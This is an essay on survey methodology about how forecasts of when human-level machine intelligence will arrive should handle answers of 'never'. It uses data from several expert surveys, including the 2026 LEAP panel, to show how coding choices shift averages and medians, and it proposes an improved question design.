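Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose a year up to 5000 or tick a "never" box, and 28 people ticked "never" for the 90% probability. An analyst who discards those answers replaces them with a guess about why people gave them. Analysts also tend to apply that guess only to sceptics, although ordinary answers can be empty or insincere too. Brandon Rohrer told Kruel that his dates were wild guesses, and most of the protesters in Frey and Pirscher's animal-welfare survey offered money. Checking only the "never" answers for bad faith therefore removes some doubters but no confident forecasters.

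Dropping people amounts to assuming, as with protest zeros, that they would have given the average answer of everyone left. We know this is false for Brandt, who can't name a date by which she would be 90% sure that HLMI will have arrived, because everyone left did name one. Leaving her out makes the group look surer that HLMI will arrive than it is.

The opposing argument is that some "never" answers don't express a probability. Sato has no view on HLMI, so an analyst who records Sato as seeing at least a 10% chance that it never arrives has invented a belief. Treating a protest as sincere can only make the group look more doubtful than it is, because "never" is later than every date.

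Both arguments are sound, but they are often framed as a choice between treating "never" as a firm denial or as worthless. The question gave the word a narrower meaning. An analyst can count each answer only for what it meant under the question's wording, and report a range for whatever the wording left open.

### What the 170 answers allow

At face value, each set of answers on Müller and Bostrom's form limits that person's probability of no arrival. It lies between 0 and 10% for the 142 people who never ticked the box, between 10% and 50% for the 21 who ticked it only at 90%, between 50% and 90% for the 5 who ticked it at 50% as well, and between 90% and 100% for the 2 who ticked it every time. (This assumes that everyone answered coherently and nobody left a field blank.) The average for the whole group is lowest if everyone is at the bottom of their range and highest if everyone is at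 the top:

> Lowest: (142 × 0 + 21 × 10 + 5 × 50 + 2 × 90) ÷ 170 = 3.8%
>
> Highest: (142 × 10 + 21 × 50 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 100) ÷ 170 = 18.4%

Other readings of the 28 give other ranges:

| Reading of the 28 "never" answers | People in the average | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are protests, so the analyst drops them | 142 | 0% | 10% |
| Each means what the question made it say | 170 | 3.8% | 18.4% |
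| All 28 people are certain that HLMI will never exist | 170 | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| They could mean anything | 170 | 0% | 24.8% |

The answers on the form contradict the third reading. Of the 28 people, 26 named a year for a 10% chance of HLMI, so at most two could have been certain that it would never arrive.

Dropping all 28 is also hard to justify, because it treats the 21 people who entered two dates before ticking "never" as though they had refused to take part. An analyst might reasonably suspect that the two who ticked the box three times were protesting, but removing only those two gives a range of 2.7% to 17.4%, nearly the same as keeping them. The people who do affect the result look sincere.

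More than half of the width of the face-value range comes from the 142 people who didn't answer "never". Each of them could have had any doubt up to 10%, which would leave the average uncertain by 8.4 percentage points even if we knew exactly what the other 28 believed.

In every row of the table, the median respondent put the probability of no arrival at 10% or less, because 142 of the 170 respondents gave a year by which they thought arrival was 90% likely. The reading of "never" does affect the average, because a small group with large doubts can raise it without changing the median.

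Bounds like these are possible only when the question attaches a probability to the answer. Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows, in which 20 of 80 answered "never" to a question about superintelligence, attached none. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that the poll's results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if its question is treated as equivalent to their 90% column. On that reading, each "never" means a chance of more than 10% that superintelligence never arrives, and the 20 fellows add at least 2.5 percentage points to the group's average probability of no arrival. If "never" meant a chance of more than 50%, they add at least 12.5 points, and if it meant certainty, they add 25. The question's wording doesn't favour any of these readings.

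### Effects on the median dates

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. They had little choice for the mean, because "never" is not a number. Entering the year 5000 for each of the 28 "never" answers would have moved the mean date for a 90% chance from 2183 to about 2647, and any other year would have given a different and equally arbitrary mean.

A median depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" has an obvious place in the order, after every date. Putting the "never" answers there changes which respondent is in the middle:

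| Probability of HLMI | "Never" | Dated answers | Middle of the dated answers | Middle when "never" comes last | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 168 | 84th–85th | 85th–86th | 2022 |
| 50% | 7 | 163 | 82nd | 85th–86th | 2040 |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | 71st–72nd | 85th–86th | 2075 |

If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for a 50% chance moves up three or four places among the 163 dated answers. It very probably stays within the "2040-50" that Müller and Bostrom give in their conclusions, since none of their four groups had a median later than 2050. The median for a 90% chance moves up 14 places among 142 dated answers, to about their 60th percentile.

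How many years that adds depends on how the dates are spread, which the published figures don't show. The median might not move at all if many people chose exactly 2075. At least 71 people, or 42% of all 170 respondents, gave 2075 or an earlier year. That share would reach half only if at least 14 more people chose exactly 2075, which is possible because people like round years. Otherwise, most respondents did not expect to be 90% sure of HLMI by 2075, and Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that experts think it "very likely (with 90% probability) by 2075" describes only those who named a date. The raw data would settle which is the case.

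The same omission could distort comparisons between groups, because the published "never" counts are totals for the whole survey. If, for example, 14 of the 43 people in the philosophy group ticked "never" at 90%, the median of the other 29 would be the 15th earliest date, while the median of the full group would be the 22nd. The published gap between the philosophers' median of 2080 and the AGI group's 2065 would then greatly understate how much the two groups disagreed.

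Walsh surveyed 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists in 2017, using the same definition of HLMI as Müller and Bostrom, and they gave much later 90% dates, with medians of 2109 and 2118. The treatment of "never" doesn't explain the whole difference. Walsh's experts also gave later 10% dates, with medians of 2035 and 2033 against 2022, and Müller and Bostrom left out only two "never" answers at that level. The two surveys reached different people, and Walsh had set out to find researchers less committed to AGI.

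His two 90% medians, 2109 and 2118, are also less exact than they look. Respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. "After 2100" has no end date, so both medians depend on the one he assumed. He doesn't say whether he counted the people who chose "never" in the total. His figures do support the conclusion that the middle answer for a 90% chance was later than 2100.

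### How published surveys code "never"

| Survey | How a respondent could answer "never" | What the analysts did |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Tick a box | Counted the answers separately and left them out of means and medians |
| Walsh, 2017 | Choose it from a list | Interpolated the medians, without stating how "never" entered them |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Enter more than 5,000 years | Counted the answers, then discarded them from the numerical analysis |
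| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | No option offered | Fitted curves on which HLMI always arrives in the end |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Type it into a number field | Replaced it with the highest number of years that other respondents gave |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Type it into a number field | Replaced it with 100,000,000 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, explains how the researchers combined people's answers but gives no rule for handling answers of "never".

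There is unusually good evidence about what "never" meant in the 2018 survey in the table. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. For the two higher levels, they asked separately about narrow systems working together and about a single broad system. Respondents could enter any number of years, and the researchers counted answers above 5,000 as "never". They say they took this threshold from Müller and Bostrom, but the list of years in that survey ended at the year 5000, only about 3,000 years away.

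Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. All 15 did so for both of the 99% milestones, but only 8 for a broad system doing 90% of tasks, 6 for narrow systems doing 90%, and 5 for narrow systems doing 50%. The count rises with the difficulty of the milestone, as expected if people were answering the question sincerely. Someone who objected to the whole survey would have had no reason to give such answers only for the harder milestones, so at least 10 of the 15 were probably sincere. Some of them also confirmed in the comment box that they meant the milestone would never happen or wasn't possible.

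Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded the 15 "never" answers because they couldn't analyse them as numbers. Among the dated answers, the median time until a 90% chance that narrow systems can do 99% of tasks was 99 years. Ranking the 15 after all the dated answers would move the median to about the 55th percentile of the dated answers.

Grace and colleagues kept the typed "never" answers, which avoids this loss. A weakness of their 2022 rule was that the date recorded for someone who typed "never" depended on how extreme the other respondents' answers were. The fixed number they used in 2023 removes that dependence. They report that their analysis was "insensitive to the value of this upper bound", which is easy to believe, since a date a million years away and one a hundred million years away both add almost nothing to the probability of HLMI this century.

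Whether an analyst keeps or drops these answers still matters, and as with the medians, it matters much more for distant dates than for nearer ones. Suppose that 5 people in 100 answer "never" throughout, and the other 95 give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. Including the 5 lowers the average only slightly, to 47.5%. But it also means that the group's average can't exceed 95% for any date, and that the other 95 people must average almost 95% for the group to reach 90%.

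Other cleaning rules affect doubters too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 95 answers that didn't contain a numeric year and 568 that were incomplete, out of 17,793. They kept a typed "never" but excluded the answers of anyone who gave dates for 10% and 50% and left the 90% field blank because no date would have been right. So two people with the same belief could have their answers treated differently. Their list of exclusions includes the number of answers deleted for each reason, but not the number of "never" answers they converted.

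They also treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year, which is sensible when someone types 2033 instead of 10. But if someone enters 50, 500 and 2,500 years on the 2023 form, this rule changes 2,500 to 477, and a person who expects a very long wait appears to be 90% sure of HLMI before being 50% sure of it.

### Can anyone be certain that it will never happen?

Some people would discard "never" answers on the principle that no one should assign a probability of exactly zero to something that might be possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly call any forecast of 0% or 100% "fundamentally flawed" unless the forecaster has inside information. Of the 157 experts in their sample, 41 made at least one such forecast on a set of short-range questions, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021.

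The principle makes sense because, under the ordinary rule for updating beliefs, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, and zero times any such factor is still zero. A researcher who gave HLMI a probability of exactly zero could watch machines take over one profession after another and have no grounds to reconsider.

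Someone who ticked "never" three times on Müller and Bostrom's form could still have put the chance just under 10%. Only Bishop is on record as giving a zero, on the question about superintelligence, and that question's menu went in steps of 1%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose between 0% and 1%, and 0% was closer.

People also write zero when they mean "negligible". In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability that machines could replace AI researchers. The median answers were 0% within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. For an occupation that respondents themselves named as among the last to be automated, the medians were 0% within 20 years and 3.5% within 50. Probably few of those who wrote 0% thought the event was strictly impossible in the shorter period but possible later. They were more likely rounding down a small probability, and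 people who tick a "never" box may be doing the same.

Whether "never" meant certainty or near-certainty makes almost no difference to the average. If the two people who ticked "never" every time were 99% sure instead of 100%, the average probability of no arrival for all 170 would change by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The distinction would matter for judging whether new evidence could change these two people's minds, but a one-time survey can't show that.

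Even a true zero wouldn't justify discarding an answer. A survey records what experts believe, even when they are overconfident, and an analyst who removes overconfident sceptics ought to remove people who are overconfident in the other direction too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept the 41 people who were too sure about self-driving cars. They found no significant difference between this group's dates and other people's for a 50% chance of any milestone. The 41 had a significantly wider gap between their 10% and 90% dates for the two 99% milestones, so they were, if anything, less sure than others about the distant future. The researchers consider the test inconclusive, and it gives no reason to treat certainty as a sign of an insincere answer.

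### A rule for deciding

An analyst should count a "never" as probability of no arrival unless the respondent has given specific evidence that it isn't a forecast of the event in the question. The best evidence is a written comment. One commenter on Müller and Bostrom's survey had "no interest or opinion" about its questions, so a "never" from that person would be uninformative. A comment can also show that the answer concerns a different event. Pat Hayes's "never" was about an artificial person like HAL, so it isn't a forecast about machines doing most jobs. A reason the respondent picks from a follow-up list is also sufficient if the list separates objections to the question from doubts about the event.

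Without a statement of that kind, the analyst needs several signs that point the same way, such as "never" at every level, the same number typed into every later field, and an insulting comment. A single odd answer elsewhere on the form isn't enough, because people who give dates contradict themselves too. An extreme answer, a quick answer, or the analyst's belief that HLMI is obviously possible isn't enough either.

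The same test has to apply to dates. If the commenter with no opinion had entered 2040, analysts should exclude that answer too. They should also write the rule down before seeing how it affects the results, for example in a preregistered plan like the one Grace and colleagues made for their 2023 analysis.

When there is no such evidence, as with the published figures for the 28, the analyst should keep the answers at face value and let readers see what depends on that. They need the number of "never" answers at each probability level and the number of blanks, since one can stand in for the other. They also need each median worked out with the "never" answers placed last and again without them, and the range for the probability of no arrival on both readings. For Müller and Bostrom's survey, a fair summary of the 90% question would be something like this:

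Of 170 respondents, 142 named a year by which they gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving, and the median of those years was 2075. The other 28 answered "never", which on this form means they gave HLMI less than a 90% chance of ever arriving. We don't know how many meant it that way. If all did, the group's average probability that HLMI never arrives is between 4% and 18%. If none did, we can estimate it only for the 142 who named a year, and it is between 0% and 10%.

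## Asking so that "never" can be understood

Someone writing a new survey can avoid most of the uncertainty about Müller and Bostrom's 28 "never" answers by replacing the single question with several short ones:

Researchers could first ask, "Is this definition of HLMI clear enough that you would know whether it had happened?", with the answers "Yes", "Partly" and "No, because...". They could then ask, "How likely is it that HLMI will exist by 2100?" and "How likely is it that HLMI will ever exist?" The next question could be "Suppose HLMI will exist one day. By what year do you think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will have arrived?" Every number field could have the option "I can't give an estimate" next to it. Researchers could also ask people who answer "never" for their main reason.

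Respondents can still answer "never" when asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is. With a label such as "never (less than a 1% chance)", they wouldn't have to decide whether they are certain or nearly certain that HLMI will never exist.

### What each question adds

If the survey asks about the definition first, Lemaire, the invented philosopher who rejects the concept, can say so instead of ticking "never". The survey can then show him a different milestone, such as a fixed list of fifty tasks. But this order invites people to look for faults that wouldn't otherwise have bothered them. AI Impacts' 2022 form put an optional box for comments on "your interpretation of this question" after the HLMI question. That avoids prompting objections, but by then people have already entered their numbers, and many will leave the box empty.

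The two probabilities distinguish a late arrival from no arrival. If the survey asked only about 2100, someone who expects HLMI in 2130 would look the same as someone who expects it never to come. If it asked only about "ever", some people would probably consider only the next hundred years.

The very small probabilities that respondents give may depend on how the question is presented. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. AI Impacts cautions that, as far as it knows, this effect has been observed only once, and that the lower numbers may be no more reliable. Still, the result is a reason not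 to read much into the difference between a respondent who enters 1% and one who answers "never".

The dates come with a condition, so they need no "never" option. Suppose p is a person's probability that HLMI will ever exist, and G(t) is the probability they give to its arrival by year t if it does exist one day. Their overall probability of arrival by year t is

> F(t) = p × G(t)

Someone who gives a 75% chance that HLMI will ever happen (p) and 2060 as the 50% date sees a 37.5% chance of HLMI by 2060. People sometimes overlook that the dates assume HLMI will happen, and the analyst can catch some of those mistakes by comparing F(2100) with the probability the same person gave for 2100 directly. Anyone who answered "never" should skip the dates, because they can't say much about when an event they consider impossible would happen.

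The option "I can't give an estimate" should appear next to each field. When Kruel interviewed him, Hector Levesque had no idea of the dates but was willing to judge what would follow HLMI, and other researchers may be able to say how likely HLMI is but not when it might arrive. AI Impacts' 2022 form had no such option. Near the end, it did ask how much thought people had given to when HLMI would be developed, with answers from "very little" to "a great deal". That question wouldn't identify Sato, who may have thought about it for years and concluded that nobody can know. A survey team that still wants a guess from Sato can ask for one on the next page and record it as a guess.

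The last question needs a list of reasons that keeps forecasts apart from objections. It might look like this:

> - Machines will never be able to do some of the work.
> - Machines could do it, but it will always cost too much or too few people will want it.
> - Governments or the public will prevent it.
> - It makes no sense to say that a machine does this work, however well it performs.
> - I object to this survey, or to questions of this kind.
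> - Something else (please write it here).

A respondent who comments that machines don't really understand anything could be making a forecast or objecting to the question, and with this list they have to choose which. The survey should also ask a random sample of the people who gave dates a similar question about their reasons, because people who object to a question in other surveys often enter ordinary numbers.

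### Three ticks, three kinds of data

Brandt, Lemaire and Sato all ticked "never" for the 90% date on the 2012 form. On the new form, their answers might be as follows:

| Question | Brandt | Lemaire | Sato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the definition clear? | Yes | No, because professions keep changing | Yes |
| Milestone shown next | HLMI | A list of fifty tasks | HLMI |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 90% | Can't give an estimate |
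| Chance of ever existing | 75% | 97% | Can't give an estimate |
| Dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, if it happens | 2035, 2060, 2150 | 2030, 2045, 2090 | Can't give an estimate |

Brandt's answers put the chance that HLMI never arrives at 25%, whereas her tick on the old form showed only that it was above 10%. Her answers are also consistent with one another, since her 2060 and 2150 dates imply an overall chance of HLMI by 2100 between 37.5% and 67.5%, and she gave 60%.

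Lemaire is more confident than Brandt, but about a different milestone, so an analyst can't average their numbers. The analyst counts Lemaire once among the people who rejected the definition of HLMI and once among the forecasts for the fifty tasks, and counts Sato as one person with no estimate. None of the three now answers "never", so none has to give a reason for it.

Pruitt would probably still answer "never", because she wants to reject the exercise. If she then chooses "I object to this survey", she has told the analyst that her answer isn't a forecast. But she could instead choose "Machines will never be able to do some of the work" because it sounds more serious, and the analyst would have to accept that, just as they would from a researcher like Mark Bishop, who would choose it sincerely.

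### The 2026 LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute used two parts of this design when it surveyed the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does.

AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, so Lemaire couldn't object that the professions will have changed by the time such a system exists.

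The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' two sets of answers gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the panellist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for these results leaves out the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who gave exactly the median answers would reach a 50% chance some time between 2050 and 2065, but a reader would naturally take the heading to mean a 50% chance by 2050.

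The typical LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and expects it around the middle of the century if it comes. This expert could name a 90% date only by giving AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2100, and so might have ticked "never" for that date on a form like Müller and Bostrom's.

The remaining 20% is harder to interpret. It includes the chance that AGI arrives later, say in 2130, and the chance that it never arrives. It also includes the chance that a system meets the performance standard but costs ten times as much as people or is kept by a company for its own use. Asking separately for the probability that AGI ever arrives would distinguish the first two cases.

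It also includes doubt about the panel. One panellist may be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 but see a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree that it does. Another may trust the panel completely and see a 20% chance that AGI won't exist. Both enter 80%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through this problem for an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and thinks the panel would wrongly report it 20% of the time when progress wasn't rapid. That person should put the chance that the panel reports rapid progress at 36%:

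> 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

In defence of such questions, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told titotal that researchers can later check forecasts about the panel's verdict and reward accuracy, and that the verdict of many experts is more trustworthy than that of one stubborn person. This argument is good for 2030 but weaker for 2100, because the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, and panellists have to imagine a vote that may take place decades after it ends. The institute took a more fragile approach in its 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. One question about AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 depended on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

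Readers also can't tell from the LEAP numbers which panellists reject the term "AGI". Someone who thinks it is an empty label could enter 95% because colleagues will surely start using it, or 10% because they will never agree on what it means. For the earlier question, titotal suggested asking people for their own probability first and for the panel's verdict separately. Asking both would help here too, since a large gap between the answers would show that a panellist expects problems with the term or with the panel's judgement.

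### Testing the questions on people first

AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while talking aloud about what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer. It lists this among the strengths of its method, but doesn't report what the testers said or which questions it changed as a result. Those details would be useful, because the sessions may have shown what some people do when they can't fill in a 90% field.

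Think-aloud sessions, in which testers voice their thoughts while filling in the form, can reveal what they mean by "never". A tester who says "never, well, not in my lifetime" is using the word to mean a long time. If another says "I'd put zero, but I don't really know what they mean", the form needs a place for objections to the definition. A handful of sessions would be enough to find such problems, though not to measure how common they are.

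The earlier LEAP survey shows how untested wording can cause mistakes. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. In a footnote, it described this as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", and in the main text it reported a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. It corrected the report after the criticism. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't remind panellists at the end what they were supposed to estimate. The institute also dropped a question about students' use of AI because so many people misunderstood it.

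The 2026 question could cause similar confusion. In the main text of its post, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote it describes the milestone as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A tester who read both would probably ask which description to use.

### What the extra questions cost

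The new questions would take more of respondents' time. AI Impacts estimated that its 2022 survey took about 15 minutes, and it limits the length of its surveys by showing most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Doing the same here would leave few people to give reasons. If a fifth of the 2,778 people who took the 2023 survey had seen the new questions, and 4% of those had answered "never", only about 22 people would have explained why. It would be better to ask everyone how likely HLMI is and save time elsewhere, for instance by asking for one conditional date instead of three. The question about reasons wouldn't lengthen the form for most people, because only those who answer "never" would see it.

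A list of reasons can also suggest reasons that people wouldn't have thought of. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about AI's harms in two ways. When researchers ticked items on a list, the use of data without consent was among the three most popular. When they wrote down the one thing that worried them most, 4% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. The list may not explain the whole difference, since people could tick several harms but had to name a single worst worry.

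Free-text answers avoid this, but someone has to sort them. O'Donovan and colleagues had 3,718, and one researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories before the team settled on 51 for the whole set. Sorting a few dozen explanations of "never" would take an afternoon. A sensible compromise is to collect free text in a pilot and build the list of reasons from the most common answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did between two waves of LEAP. Showing the reasons in random order would also stop the first one from getting extra ticks because of its position.

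Offering "I can't give an estimate" as an answer will lead to fewer forecasts, just as "don't know" boxes led to fewer opinions in the experiments on public attitudes. Analysts should publish how many people chose that answer beside every median, or the survey will seem to describe the whole field rather than only those willing to forecast.

New questions also make results harder to compare with older ones. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 so it can report changes over time, and small differences in wording have moved the dates in its results by decades. A survey team can protect the comparison by giving a random half of its respondents the old form and the other half the new one, though each form then has a smaller sample.

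This split would also help to interpret the old form. Suppose 16% of the first half tick "never" at 90%, while in the second half 9% give HLMI less than a 90% chance of ever existing, 4% can't give an estimate, and 3% reject the definition. Since both halves come from the same population, it would be reasonable to infer that only a little over half of the old ticks reflect a probability below 90%. The inference would hold for researchers surveyed that year, but perhaps not for those surveyed in 2012.

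### Should surveys ask for these probabilities at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues object in principle to surveys that ask AI researchers for predictions. They write that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". In their view, AI Impacts' 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, although research on other technologies suggests that the people closest to the work are usually less certain about it than people slightly further from it. They prefer to ask scientists about their field, its priorities and their worries.

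Grace had already answered a version of this criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite. She argues that every policy decision already rests on a guess, that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision, and that uncertain answers can disprove a false assumption. For example, people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, but the surveys showed that many researchers gave it a real chance. She also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that researchers' predictions differ so widely that most must be fairly wrong.

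O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a form that accepts only numbers hides how uncertain people are, and none of this solves that problem. Sato's made-up answer of 2060 makes the field look better informed than it is.

But their own survey shows that avoiding probabilities doesn't solve the problem. They asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without giving a definition. Of those who answered, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither". Someone who gives AGI a 95% chance should disagree, since 95% isn't inevitable, but so should someone who gives it no chance. "Neither" could come from someone who thinks the odds are even, someone with no view, or someone like Lemaire. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers depend on how each researcher understood the term, but still call those who disagreed "AGI non-believers".

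They also praise a survey in which 76% of 475 AAAI members thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But an expert who must choose between "unlikely" and "likely" is forecasting just as much as one who enters 30%, and the vaguer answer gives the analyst less information.

The better response to O'Donovan and colleagues' objection is to keep asking for probabilities but make it easy to decline. If 60 out of 100 researchers chose "I can't give an estimate" when asked whether HLMI will ever exist, that would strongly support O'Donovan and colleagues' view of how uncertain the field is, and a survey that required a number could not have produced that evidence.
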